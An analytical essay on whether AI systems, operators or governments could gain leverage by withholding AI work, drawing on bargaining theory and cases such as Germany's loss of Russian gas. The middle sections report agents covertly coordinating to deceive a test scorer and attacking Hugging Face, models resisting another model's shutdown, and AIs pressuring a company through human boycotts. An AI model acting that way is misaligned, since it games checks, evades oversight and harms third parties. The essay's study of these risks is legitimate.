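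The experiment measured the AIs' stated attitudes, not whether they would refuse work. An AI that agrees slightly more with a statement about restructuring society may go on summarising documents as before. Hall, Imas and Nguyen thought agents might shirk or sabotage work if they judged the system unfair, but left that for later research. They also saw signs in the AIs' writing that some had recognised they were in a study.

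Critics object that the AIs were only playing a part. A language model learns from human writing, including many accounts of tedious jobs and unreasonable managers. When a prompt puts the model in such a job, it continues in the voice of a fed-up worker. The experimenters largely accept this and do not claim that the models are conscious. They reply that a role can still affect how an agent decides an insurance claim or sorts job applications.

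A city with no working lifts would face much the same disruption whether the systems' refusal was sincere or role-played. The role-play objection matters more to how long a refusal would last, because new instructions can give a model a different role and an operator can delete or rewrite its notes. Hall, Imas and Nguyen warn that operators may seldom read those notes, since agents write them for other agents, and that filtering them heavily could also remove useful lessons. But an operator facing an open strike would have strong reason to read them.

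### Backups, messages and the agents of July 2026

Human employees can coordinate quickly, as they did when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and he returned within days. According to a sceptical argument published in June 2026, AI systems could not do the same to the company that runs them. The company would restore the model from a backup made before the trouble began, and the strikers would have to win over the restored copies or rely on people for help. The argument rests on the assumptions that an instance's aims persist only weakly and that it has little contact with other instances. For example, an instance might get a message onto a blog outside the company's control, but could not make many other instances read it.

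Its author later withdrew the claim about communication. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the claim was already out of date when he made it. He also moved his forecast for roughly human-level AI from early 2030 to mid-2029.

The best-documented case dates from July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it during six days at OpenAI and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 later joined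 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation did not cover the May boards, so that earlier date relies on OpenAI's account.

Many of these agents had received problems that, by mistake, had no solution. Their shared objective was to get a passing score anyway by deceiving the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly.

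The newcomers' behaviour is relevant to the argument about backups because a restored copy would also arrive with no memory of the dispute. In July, agents with no earlier part in the project adopted it after reading a message board. The project also continued after individual members stopped taking part. About ten hours after the first agent set up the board, another agent with the same problem arrived, received a file of the research so far, and became the main organiser. But all of this depended on the board still being there, and a company that restored its systems to break a strike would presumably remove the strikers' message board as well.

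### Acting together at a cost

Workers are also tempted to let others do the striking, because each gains if the strike succeeds but would rather keep earning in the meantime. Unions use strike pay, persuasion and social pressure to counter this.

The agents of July 2026 developed some similar practices. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the main organiser sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had taken on work from the organiser, directly or through others. The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but coordination sometimes failed and conflicts broke out.

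Some agents also took risks for the group. Certain experiments could help the others learn about the scorer but would probably make the agent that ran them fail its own test. The organiser assigned recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had already lost its chance of a good score, but that its help could save hundreds of others. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), another agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. In a laboratory study summarised in Dietrich's *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), all seven models tested sometimes resisted the shutdown of another model, although nobody had asked them to.

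This is much stronger evidence of joint action than a questionnaire about unions, but it has limits. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. The message total comes from a copy of the board, but much of the account of what the agents were trying to do depends on this kind of reading.

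The organisation was also fragile, because a group of agents can lose all its leaders at once when their sessions end. Early on 12 July a large number of agents stopped at the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because the attack had produced little of use. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer.

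The agents weren't refusing to work, either. They worked hard toward a goal their tests had given them, and they tried to take the score they were after without asking anyone for it. The incident shows that agents can communicate, divide up work and accept individual losses, but they didn't withhold anything from OpenAI until the company met a condition.

### A demand that somebody could grant

Even if all the city's maintenance systems refused to work, they could bargain only if they wanted something the city or the operator could provide. They might ask for more computing power, a promise not to retrain them, or a guarantee that they would stay in use.

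Delay might favour the machines, because an idle system has no rent to pay and no family to feed. In Rubinstein's model, the more patient party gets a larger share, so a system that lost nothing by waiting could take nearly everything. This is perhaps the best bargaining argument for machine leverage, but it assumes that the operator also only waits. If the operator is working on a fix, every day of delay brings a risk that the system will lose its bargaining position altogether.

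Suppose each day of delay reduces the value of a deal to the city by 1%, and each day there is a 3% chance that engineers will finish retraining the system and end its refusal. If that risk is treated simply as the system's loss from delay, the system loses three times as much per day as the city and gets a quarter of the surplus. Its true share would be lower, because the city gains if the retraining works.

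The operator has other advantages that no employer has over a human union. It can start a hundred copies of a refusing system, make each a different offer, and find the smallest one that any of them accepts. It can also change the system's aims, which makes it hard for the system to gain strength as Schelling's bargainers did, by binding itself to a demand. And if the operator promises not to retrain the system, it can break the promise a month later, when the dispute is over and the replacement is ready. A system that foresaw this would have little reason to accept the promise, unless the law gave it rights that a court would enforce on its behalf.

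Systems might get round some of these difficulties by recruiting people. For example, an AI that had caught a company official lying to it could persuade a few widely read bloggers to call for a boycott until the company disciplined him. The company would know what it had to concede to end the boycott, and it couldn't stop the boycott by restoring a backup of the AI, because the participants would be people. However, the pressure would come from customers refusing to buy, so the AI would be using persuasion rather than withdrawing its labour. After one such boycott, the company would probably also train its next models to be more submissive.

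### Joint behaviour without an agreement

Most of these objections assume that AI systems would plan a strike together, so the operator could stop it by cutting off their messages, removing the organisers and restoring copies with no record of the plan. A defender of machines' bargaining power can reply that systems with the same training may behave alike without any plan. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that share models, data or instructions can make the same errors at the same time, and that large-scale failure doesn't always require deliberate coordination.

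In the city, 5,000 instances of one model might sign off lift repairs. Suppose a training change makes the model a little less willing to approve a repair when the maintenance records are incomplete. Nobody notices while the records are complete. Then a contractor falls behind with its paperwork, and every instance refuses to approve repairs to the affected lifts. The instances haven't communicated, so there are no messages to intercept and no organiser to remove. Restoring them from last week's backup doesn't help if last week's model had the same training, because the restored copies will refuse for the same reason.

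Nor would an instance be tempted to leave the striking to others, as a human worker might, because it has no good reason to expect thousands of identical instances facing the same facts to decide differently. The instances could even all attach the same condition to their refusal, that the city complete the records before the lifts go back into service. The city would know what they wanted, could provide it, and would have good reason to expect the work to resume. The refusal may well be sensible in this example, but the same mechanism would work for a condition that the city had good reason to reject.

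The July agents give this reply some support. Those with impossible problems had usually started looking for ways to cheat before they discovered one another. Similar agents in similar situations had reached the same aim separately, and the message board then let them divide the work. In the overwork experiment, repetitive work also reduced stated faith in the system in models from three companies, but only Sonnet's views on unions and redistribution changed. Such behaviour may therefore be much more uniform among copies of one model than across a market with several models.

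Shared training also means that the operator can correct one model and use it to replace all 5,000 instances. But the operator first has to find out what the instances are responding to, and an older model works as a replacement only if it lacks the same disposition and can still do the job. A human strike can collapse when a few members go back to work, but instances that refuse for the same trained reason have no agreement to break. The stoppage would therefore last until somebody changed or replaced the model, or dealt with whatever had triggered the refusal.

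## The view that the power belongs to owners and governments

Those who think the power belongs to people start from the fact that whoever retrains or replaces a refusing model normally works for the operator. They see an AI system as a means of withholding work, much as a valve withholds water, and think any concessions go to whoever controls the system.

The case for this view rests partly on law and partly on engineering. An AI system runs on chips that a company owns or rents, and customers usually reach it through accounts that the company can suspend. The law treats the system as property, so its owner keeps what it earns. The operator also easily meets the conditions for bargaining that are hard for machines to meet. Its aims outlast any session, and it can stop thousands of instances by changing a setting, without having to persuade any of them. It can also name its price and sign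 a contract that a court will enforce against it. The operator itself has to obey the government of the country where its staff and data centres are.

A model might still refuse work, but the operator would probably treat the refusal as a defect. Customers who had to give something up to get the service back would negotiate with the operator rather than the model.

### Trade and networks as sources of power

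The economist Albert Hirschman, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), asked how a country could gain power over others through peaceful commerce. He described a supply effect, in which imports such as oil and grain make a country stronger. His more original point was the influence effect. Any sovereign state can stop trading, so a partner that would suffer from the interruption has a reason to stay on good terms. This influence grows with the partner's gains from the trade, how long and painful adjusting to their loss would be, and the strength of the partner's domestic groups that depend on the trade and lobby to protect it.

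Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending this trade would have disrupted the whole Bulgarian economy but barely affected Germany's.

The city and its provider are in a similar position if the provider is large. With an equal split, each side loses 17.5 each day the work stops. That is 23% of the 77.5 the city normally gets, but only 0.4% of the income of a provider that earns 22.5 a day from each of 200 such cities. The provider can probably wait longer as a result, which gives it the advantage in Rubinstein's model.

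Hirschman mostly looked at pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) looked at networks, such as those that carry payments and internet traffic. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers want to connect where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

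One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between thousands of banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks under sanctions. Farrell and Newman stress that a state with a hub on its territory has this power only if it also has laws and agencies through which it can give orders to the hub's owner.

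Hosted AI models have some features of a hub. Customers all over the world send work to a few companies, several of them American. The United States already used its export-control system for advanced chips, and in June 2026 it applied that system to two AI models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

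Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites reporting by Politico that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

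Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

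The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US billing address does not show that a customer is a US citizen, and many requests come from other companies' software, with no individual logged in to Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the control could cover a foreign employee who used the model only through an employer's internal tools. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access, cut off users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to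 use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

The operator could not tell its users apart by nationality, so an order to cut off some of them led it to cut off all of them. This harmed American firms more than the order's wording required. If operators respond by checking users' nationality in advance, a future government could cut off one country's users with much less harm to its own citizens.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the closest substitute the company offered. Customers whose software let them choose between models could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model and accept somewhat worse results. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products had more to fix, but none had used it for more than three days.

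On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Bove says there were more than 100, including federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said that this classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but that it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

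Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

People still disagree about whether the suspension was necessary. Anthropic tested the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that several less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, could also identify them, though Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. Officials may also have had wider concerns, since Business Standard relays reports that the White House worried about a group linked to China gaining access to Mythos.

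### Who had leverage over whom

The government had the clearest leverage, which was over Anthropic. The company had refused to withdraw Fable 5 when asked, but it complied with the order the same day while saying publicly that the order was unjustified. Each day of the suspension cost it sales of its best product. The government did not describe the suspension as a bargaining move, but it held back something Anthropic wanted and returned it after the company had changed the product and made commitments. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and described some of the commitments as a continuation of that work, so not all of them were new concessions.

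Anthropic also had some leverage, because American customers had lost the models too and the government relied on Anthropic for help with testing and cybersecurity. The government allowed US organisations back first. This may be because they pressed for it, or equally because a list of known American users was easier to approve.

The US government had power over foreign customers but did not use it to bargain. Officials made no demand of India or Europe, so no concession by either could have ended the suspension. But the episode made a future threat easier to believe.

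Indian executives drew that conclusion quickly. Ashish Tandon, head of the security company Indusface, told Business Standard that the models had disappeared within ninety minutes and that customers should "assume anything single-sourced can be withdrawn". Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the AI company Sarvam, warned against confusing access with ownership. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, recommended smaller Indian and Chinese open-source models, even if they took more work to use. "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" he asked. Tandon and Kumar run businesses that could gain if Indian customers bought from Indian companies, but the weakness they described was real.

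Europeans had faced a similar problem two months earlier, in April, when Anthropic offered an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which excluded many European banks. The French company Mistral AI responded by starting work on its own model. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. Both reactions made sense, because a restriction that protects banks from attackers also leaves the excluded banks dependent on someone else's decision.

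The suspension is strong evidence of who can stop an AI service, but only weak evidence of how much they could extract by doing so. Fable 5 was not a chokepoint by itself, because it was too new and its substitutes were too good. The government's authority over several leading AI companies is closer to a chokepoint, because a customer that replaces one American supplier with another is still exposed to the same government's decisions. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

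### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in the year, before the government stopped it from selling in June, Anthropic had refused to sell on the government's terms. Its contracts barred customers from using Claude to fight with autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But in January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

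Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

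Like any customer that dislikes a supplier's terms, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI within days of the refusal. But it could also stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it, which in Nash's model lowers what the supplier would get without a deal. Suppose the city could harm its provider in the same way, so that without an agreement the provider would lose 10 a day instead of earning 5. The surplus would rise from 35 to 50, and the provider's take would fall from 22.5 to 15. Nash's assumptions rule out moves of this kind, but a government can often make them.

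Despite the pressure, Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court, perhaps partly because a public refusal is hard to take back, as Schelling's account of commitment would suggest. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so it could manage without Claude, but removing them took months.

The lawsuits had mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of two designations was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a different statute that does not require hostile intent. The company has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

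The appeals court accepted as reasonable the department's fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. During an operation, it makes little difference to a commander whether the model or the firm behind it refuses.

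Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. An operator may therefore influence what work gets done even if it can't switch anything off, because its training choices stay in the product. This supports the view that power belongs to owners, but their control is less simple than opening and closing a valve. The people who train a model can't foresee every refusal, and Anthropic had to resolve some of Claude's refusals after they occurred.

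### OpenAI and Cursor

Private companies cut each other off too. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from different suppliers. SpaceX, which is controlled by Elon Musk and owns a competing AI business, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that it would not provide Cursor with future models.

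AI suppliers had restricted customers' access before. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted the programming tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and revoked OpenAI's access two months later.

Cursor had a good fallback. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still use those models through their own OpenAI accounts or other companies' cloud services, and Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity for Claude on the day of the announcement. Truell had reason to play down the damage, and that 5% might include some of the most demanding work. Even so, Cursor had several other suppliers and 76 days' notice, whereas Fable 5's customers had no warning.

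The cut-off never took full effect. OpenAI temporarily extended access past the deadline, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the GPT-6 family, including the powerful Astra model. OpenAI got stronger protections over how Grok Build could use its models and their outputs.

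This case is closer to the textbook model than the others. The supplier threatened to leave, and the two sides negotiated and settled on terms that each could value. They did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders cannot tell who gave up more. OpenAI may have won its protections by threatening to leave, but it may also have found that a customer able to replace it so easily was worth keeping.

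### The Newag trains

Cursor rented access to its models, so it knew that the supplier could end that access. Lower Silesian Railways, a Polish operator, faced a less obvious form of control over trains it was already running. It hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul some of the trains, which were built by the manufacturer Newag. In 2022 several of them would not start after the overhaul, although the mechanics could find nothing broken. SPS brought in members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who extracted and analysed the software from the trains' onboard computers.

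In December 2023 the researchers publicly alleged that the software contained deliberate locks. They said that one version disabled a train after ten days without normal running, as would happen during a long overhaul, and that another checked the train's satellite position against the coordinates of workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. They also described an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released a lock. Newag denied installing such locks, suggested that someone else might have interfered with the software, and took the researchers and SPS to court.

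If the researchers are right, the locks let the manufacturer pressure customers without making an explicit demand. A railway would see that its trains failed at one workshop and that the manufacturer could restart them, and might send the next ones to the manufacturer. Klein and colleagues described press owners who could blame a price increase on breakdowns, and a lock that looks like a fault would work in much the same way. The manufacturer also keeps some of the trust it would lose by openly cutting customers off, at least until somebody finds the lock in the code.

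The case qualifies the idea that power belongs to owners, because legal ownership of a machine may be worth little if another party controls its software. A city that bought its repair robots outright could have the same problem. It might find it harder to get help than SPS did, because a condition that a model learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, which nobody can yet read the way they can read a condition written in ordinary code.

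### Who pays for a cut-off

Critics of this view point out that operators depend on revenue from the service. An operator that cuts off a customer loses that customer's payments, and other customers may start to look for alternatives.

Suppose the provider with 200 cities stops work in one of them and forces it to pay 5 a day more. If just one of the other 199 is alarmed enough to improve its fallback from 60 to 90, the provider will get 15 a day less from that city once the contract is renewed, three times what it gained. If 20 cities do the same, it loses 300 a day. On these figures, a provider would openly coerce a city only if it were very short-sighted or confident that its customers had nowhere else to go.

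Actual customers may react less strongly, because a fallback costs money and a city may think it will never be the target. But fear of a cut-off can affect an operator even when the operator did not choose the cut-off. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove described the chance of the government switching off its models again as a risk to those plans.

Defenders of the view reply that the operator's restraint doesn't protect anyone from the operator's government. Suppose the government collects a fifth of the provider's income in tax. When it orders the provider to stop serving a foreign city, the city and the provider lose 35 a day between them, and the government loses 3.5. If officials value the diplomatic pressure or the security benefit at 10 a day, they will order the provider to stop, even though it would never have chosen to. An operator that promises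 not to abandon its customers therefore can't fully reassure them, because its government could still order it to cut them off.

The government's share of the cost is small at first but can grow. A month of this policy would bring it a net gain of 195. If 20 foreign cities responded by improving their fallbacks over the next two years, the government would then lose 60 a day in tax, erasing that gain in less than four days. Farrell and Newman similarly argue that states that fear a chokepoint in a network have reason to build ways around it. Exporters that have restricted gas or rare earths to pressure other countries take the same risk. But the officials who give the order may have left office before tax revenue falls.

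A government also loses more from a withdrawal when its own economy uses the same systems. The June order shut out American companies, and removing Claude from the Pentagon took months. The reply is therefore strongest where the government can withdraw the systems from foreigners alone and has plenty of substitutes at home.

Hirschman later criticised his own theory for paying too little attention to how the weaker country would react. In *Beyond Asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a dependent country, such as Bulgaria in its relations with Germany, often works harder to escape than the dominant country works to keep it dependent, because the relationship matters much more to the weaker side. Vembu and Mistral AI reacted similarly within weeks of losing access or failing to get it. The success of such efforts depends on whether a dependent country can build or buy an adequate substitute before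 somebody uses the dependence against it.

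## The view that substitutes would blunt the threat

Sceptics think customers would usually find a substitute in time, even if the customers themselves doubt it beforehand. When an input becomes scarce, its users give up the least valuable uses first, buy elsewhere, and try methods that were not worth the trouble while the input was cheap. A supplier that carries out its threat starts this process, so the withdrawal loses force the longer it lasts. Sceptics accept that losing automated labour would be painful, but doubt that it would hurt enough, for long enough, to win large concessions.

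The argument applies no matter who stops the work. An operator that cuts off a city sends it to a competitor, and a government that cuts off foreigners sends them to suppliers in other countries. Even when a model itself refuses a task, users can turn to other companies' models, which are trained differently and may not refuse it.

### Why a small input usually costs little to lose

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when one industry suffers a small setback in an economy that uses its resources efficiently, total output falls by the size of the setback times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For an input that firms buy, the loss is roughly its share of costs times the fraction that disappears. If AI makes up 5% of costs and 1% of it stops, output falls by about 0.05%.

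On this view, firms keep buying an input until one more unit would add only as much as it costs. The last unit is therefore worth only its price, even if the first few were indispensable. If a city uses AI to plan every van's route, drivers could have planned some of those routes almost as well, so the city would lose little by giving up AI for them. By Hulten's theorem, it makes no difference how many other industries depend on the input, so a power company and a supermarket chain with equal sales would matter equally to the economy.

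That seems implausible for oil. Sharp rises in its price have preceded almost all US recessions and seem to do more damage than the oil industry's size would suggest, according to Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017). Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed how to correct the theorem for large shocks. As an input becomes scarcer, the firms that still need it bid up its price. If other inputs are poor replacements, its share of costs rises, and each further unit lost does more harm than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi found that accounting for such effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

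### Losing nine-tenths of AI

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. In the simplest model, an economy combines AI with everything else it uses, such as people, machines and buildings, and σ stays constant. If AI's cost share is *s* and a fraction *q* of it remains, output as a share of its normal level is

[*s* × *q*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

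With a 5% cost share and 90% of AI gone, *s* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5 both exponents equal −1. The AI term is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, the brackets add up to 1.45, and output is 1/1.45, or 69% of normal. The economy loses 31%. (At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, and *q*^*s* replaces it.)

| Elasticity | Loss if 10% of AI stops | Loss if 50% stops | Loss if 90% stops |
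|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate (share × shock) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 13% | 79% |

Hulten's rule works well when only a tenth of AI stops, and the elasticity of substitution hardly matters. If nine-tenths stops, the elasticity determines whether the economy suffers a downturn or collapses. Above 1, the economy can still produce without AI, so at an elasticity of 2, losing all of it would cut output by only about 10%. At 1 or below, output falls towards zero as the last of the AI disappears.

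Sceptics can use the same formula to argue that the more harm a joint withdrawal does, the more its members can earn by leaving it. At an elasticity of 0.5, losing nine-tenths of AI makes each remaining unit worth nearly 48 times its normal price, and a provider that kept working could charge accordingly.

The 5% cost share may also be too low for an economy that has automated most of its work. Raising it to 20% increases the loss at an elasticity of 0.5 from 31% to 64%. The model also assumes that the remaining AI is used where it is most valuable. If the remaining systems write advertisements while hospital scheduling goes undone, the economy loses more than the table shows.

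### Why the elasticity rises with time

On the first day of a stoppage, a city can replace AI only with people who already know the work and are available. After three months it has trained some clerks. After a year it may have installed another provider's system and changed its permit rules to require fewer checks. Economists call this tendency for substitution to become easier over time the Le Chatelier principle.

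If the elasticity were 0.2 in the first week, 0.5 after three months and 1 after a year, the loss would fall from 79% to 31% and then to 11%. Those dates are guesses. The 79% overstates the damage in the first week, because the formula counts work missed today as output lost today, while stocks and recent maintenance would delay much of the harm. The damage, and with it the leverage of a party seeking concessions, would probably peak some weeks into the stoppage, after stocks have run out and before replacements have arrived.

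### Germany without Russian gas

At the beginning of 2022, Germany relied on Russia for about 55% of its natural gas. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues (2022) published *What if?*, which forecast that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. They called this loss "substantial but manageable". Baqaee had earlier shown how much damage the loss of a critical input can do.

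Moll, Schularick and Zachmann later described the reaction in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%. The head of an industry-financed institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed people. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

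The critics feared that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, less medicine and in the end worse hospital care. If no substitution were possible at any link in this chain, a 20% cut in gas would reduce all industrial production by 20%. But even a little flexibility makes the loss much smaller. Gas made up about 1% of Germany's spending. With that share, the formula above shows a 20% cut in gas reducing output by 20% at an elasticity of zero, but by only 2.7% at an elasticity of 0.05.

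Moll and colleagues think many industrialists were right about their own plants but wrong about the country. A chemical plant may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but its customers can import it. An economy can therefore be flexible even if none of its factories are. Similarly, a delivery firm that could not run without its AI dispatcher might have to close, but a competitor that still employed human dispatchers could take over its customers.

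Germany was still buying Russian gas when Russia cut the supply. Russia reduced the flow through the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, to 40% of capacity in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped it on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline in September. From July 2022 to March 2023, German gas consumption was about 20% lower than in previous years, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Imports from other countries replaced much of the missing gas. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20%, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of how people adapted, including a glassmaker that switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil. GDP grew by 1.9% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

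Nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas, so these figures don't test the forecasts directly. But they make the highest forecasts very hard to defend, because with growth near zero, a 12% loss would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%. Moll and Schularick were judging a forecast they had helped to make, but Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that events had confirmed it.

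Hassan added that such forecasts assume a government lets prices rise. Bachmann and colleagues had advised Germany to commit to high fossil energy prices for an extended period, because people have more reason to find alternatives when gas is expensive. The subsidy that Germany introduced in 2023 kept most of that incentive. It covered 80% of a household's earlier consumption, so a household that used less gas still saved the full market price of each unit it cut. If a city responded to an AI stoppage by capping the price of the remaining service, customers would have less reason to do without it, and the shortage would last longer.

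GDP also doesn't capture some of the harm. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950, though some of the inflation behind that fall had other causes. Officials deciding whether to give in would probably hear more about wages and heating bills than about total output.

The German case supports the sceptics about the effects of a cut-off, but the threat had some effect before Russia carried it out. Fear of losing the gas kept Germany from imposing an embargo, and Moll and colleagues argue that it also made the government more cautious about supporting Ukraine. They calculate that Germany could have got through the winter even if the gas had stopped at the end of March, with storage about 25% full at the end of the heating season instead of about 65%. If they are right, Russia's influence rested partly on an exaggerated belief about how much Germany needed Russian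 gas, and Russia destroyed that belief by acting on the threat. By September Russia's share of German gas imports was zero, so Russia had no supply left to withhold.

In 2021, before the invasion, Russia had also quietly held back almost 20% of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe and kept the storage sites it controlled in Germany nearly empty. Commentators offered technical, commercial and legal explanations, and governments felt no urgency. An AI operator could likewise weaken a city's fallback before any open dispute, for example by letting the manual override fall into disrepair.

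### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in small quantities, notably in the strong magnets of electric motors. China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Officials approved applications slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki halted production of one of its small cars in Japan.

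Hulten's theorem implies that this should hardly have mattered, because American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals cost about $170 million in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1% of US GDP. More arrived inside magnets and finished goods, but the total was still a tiny share of GDP. However, a carmaker cannot make up for a missing magnet with more steel or workers. It can design a motor that needs no rare earths, but not in time for next month's production.

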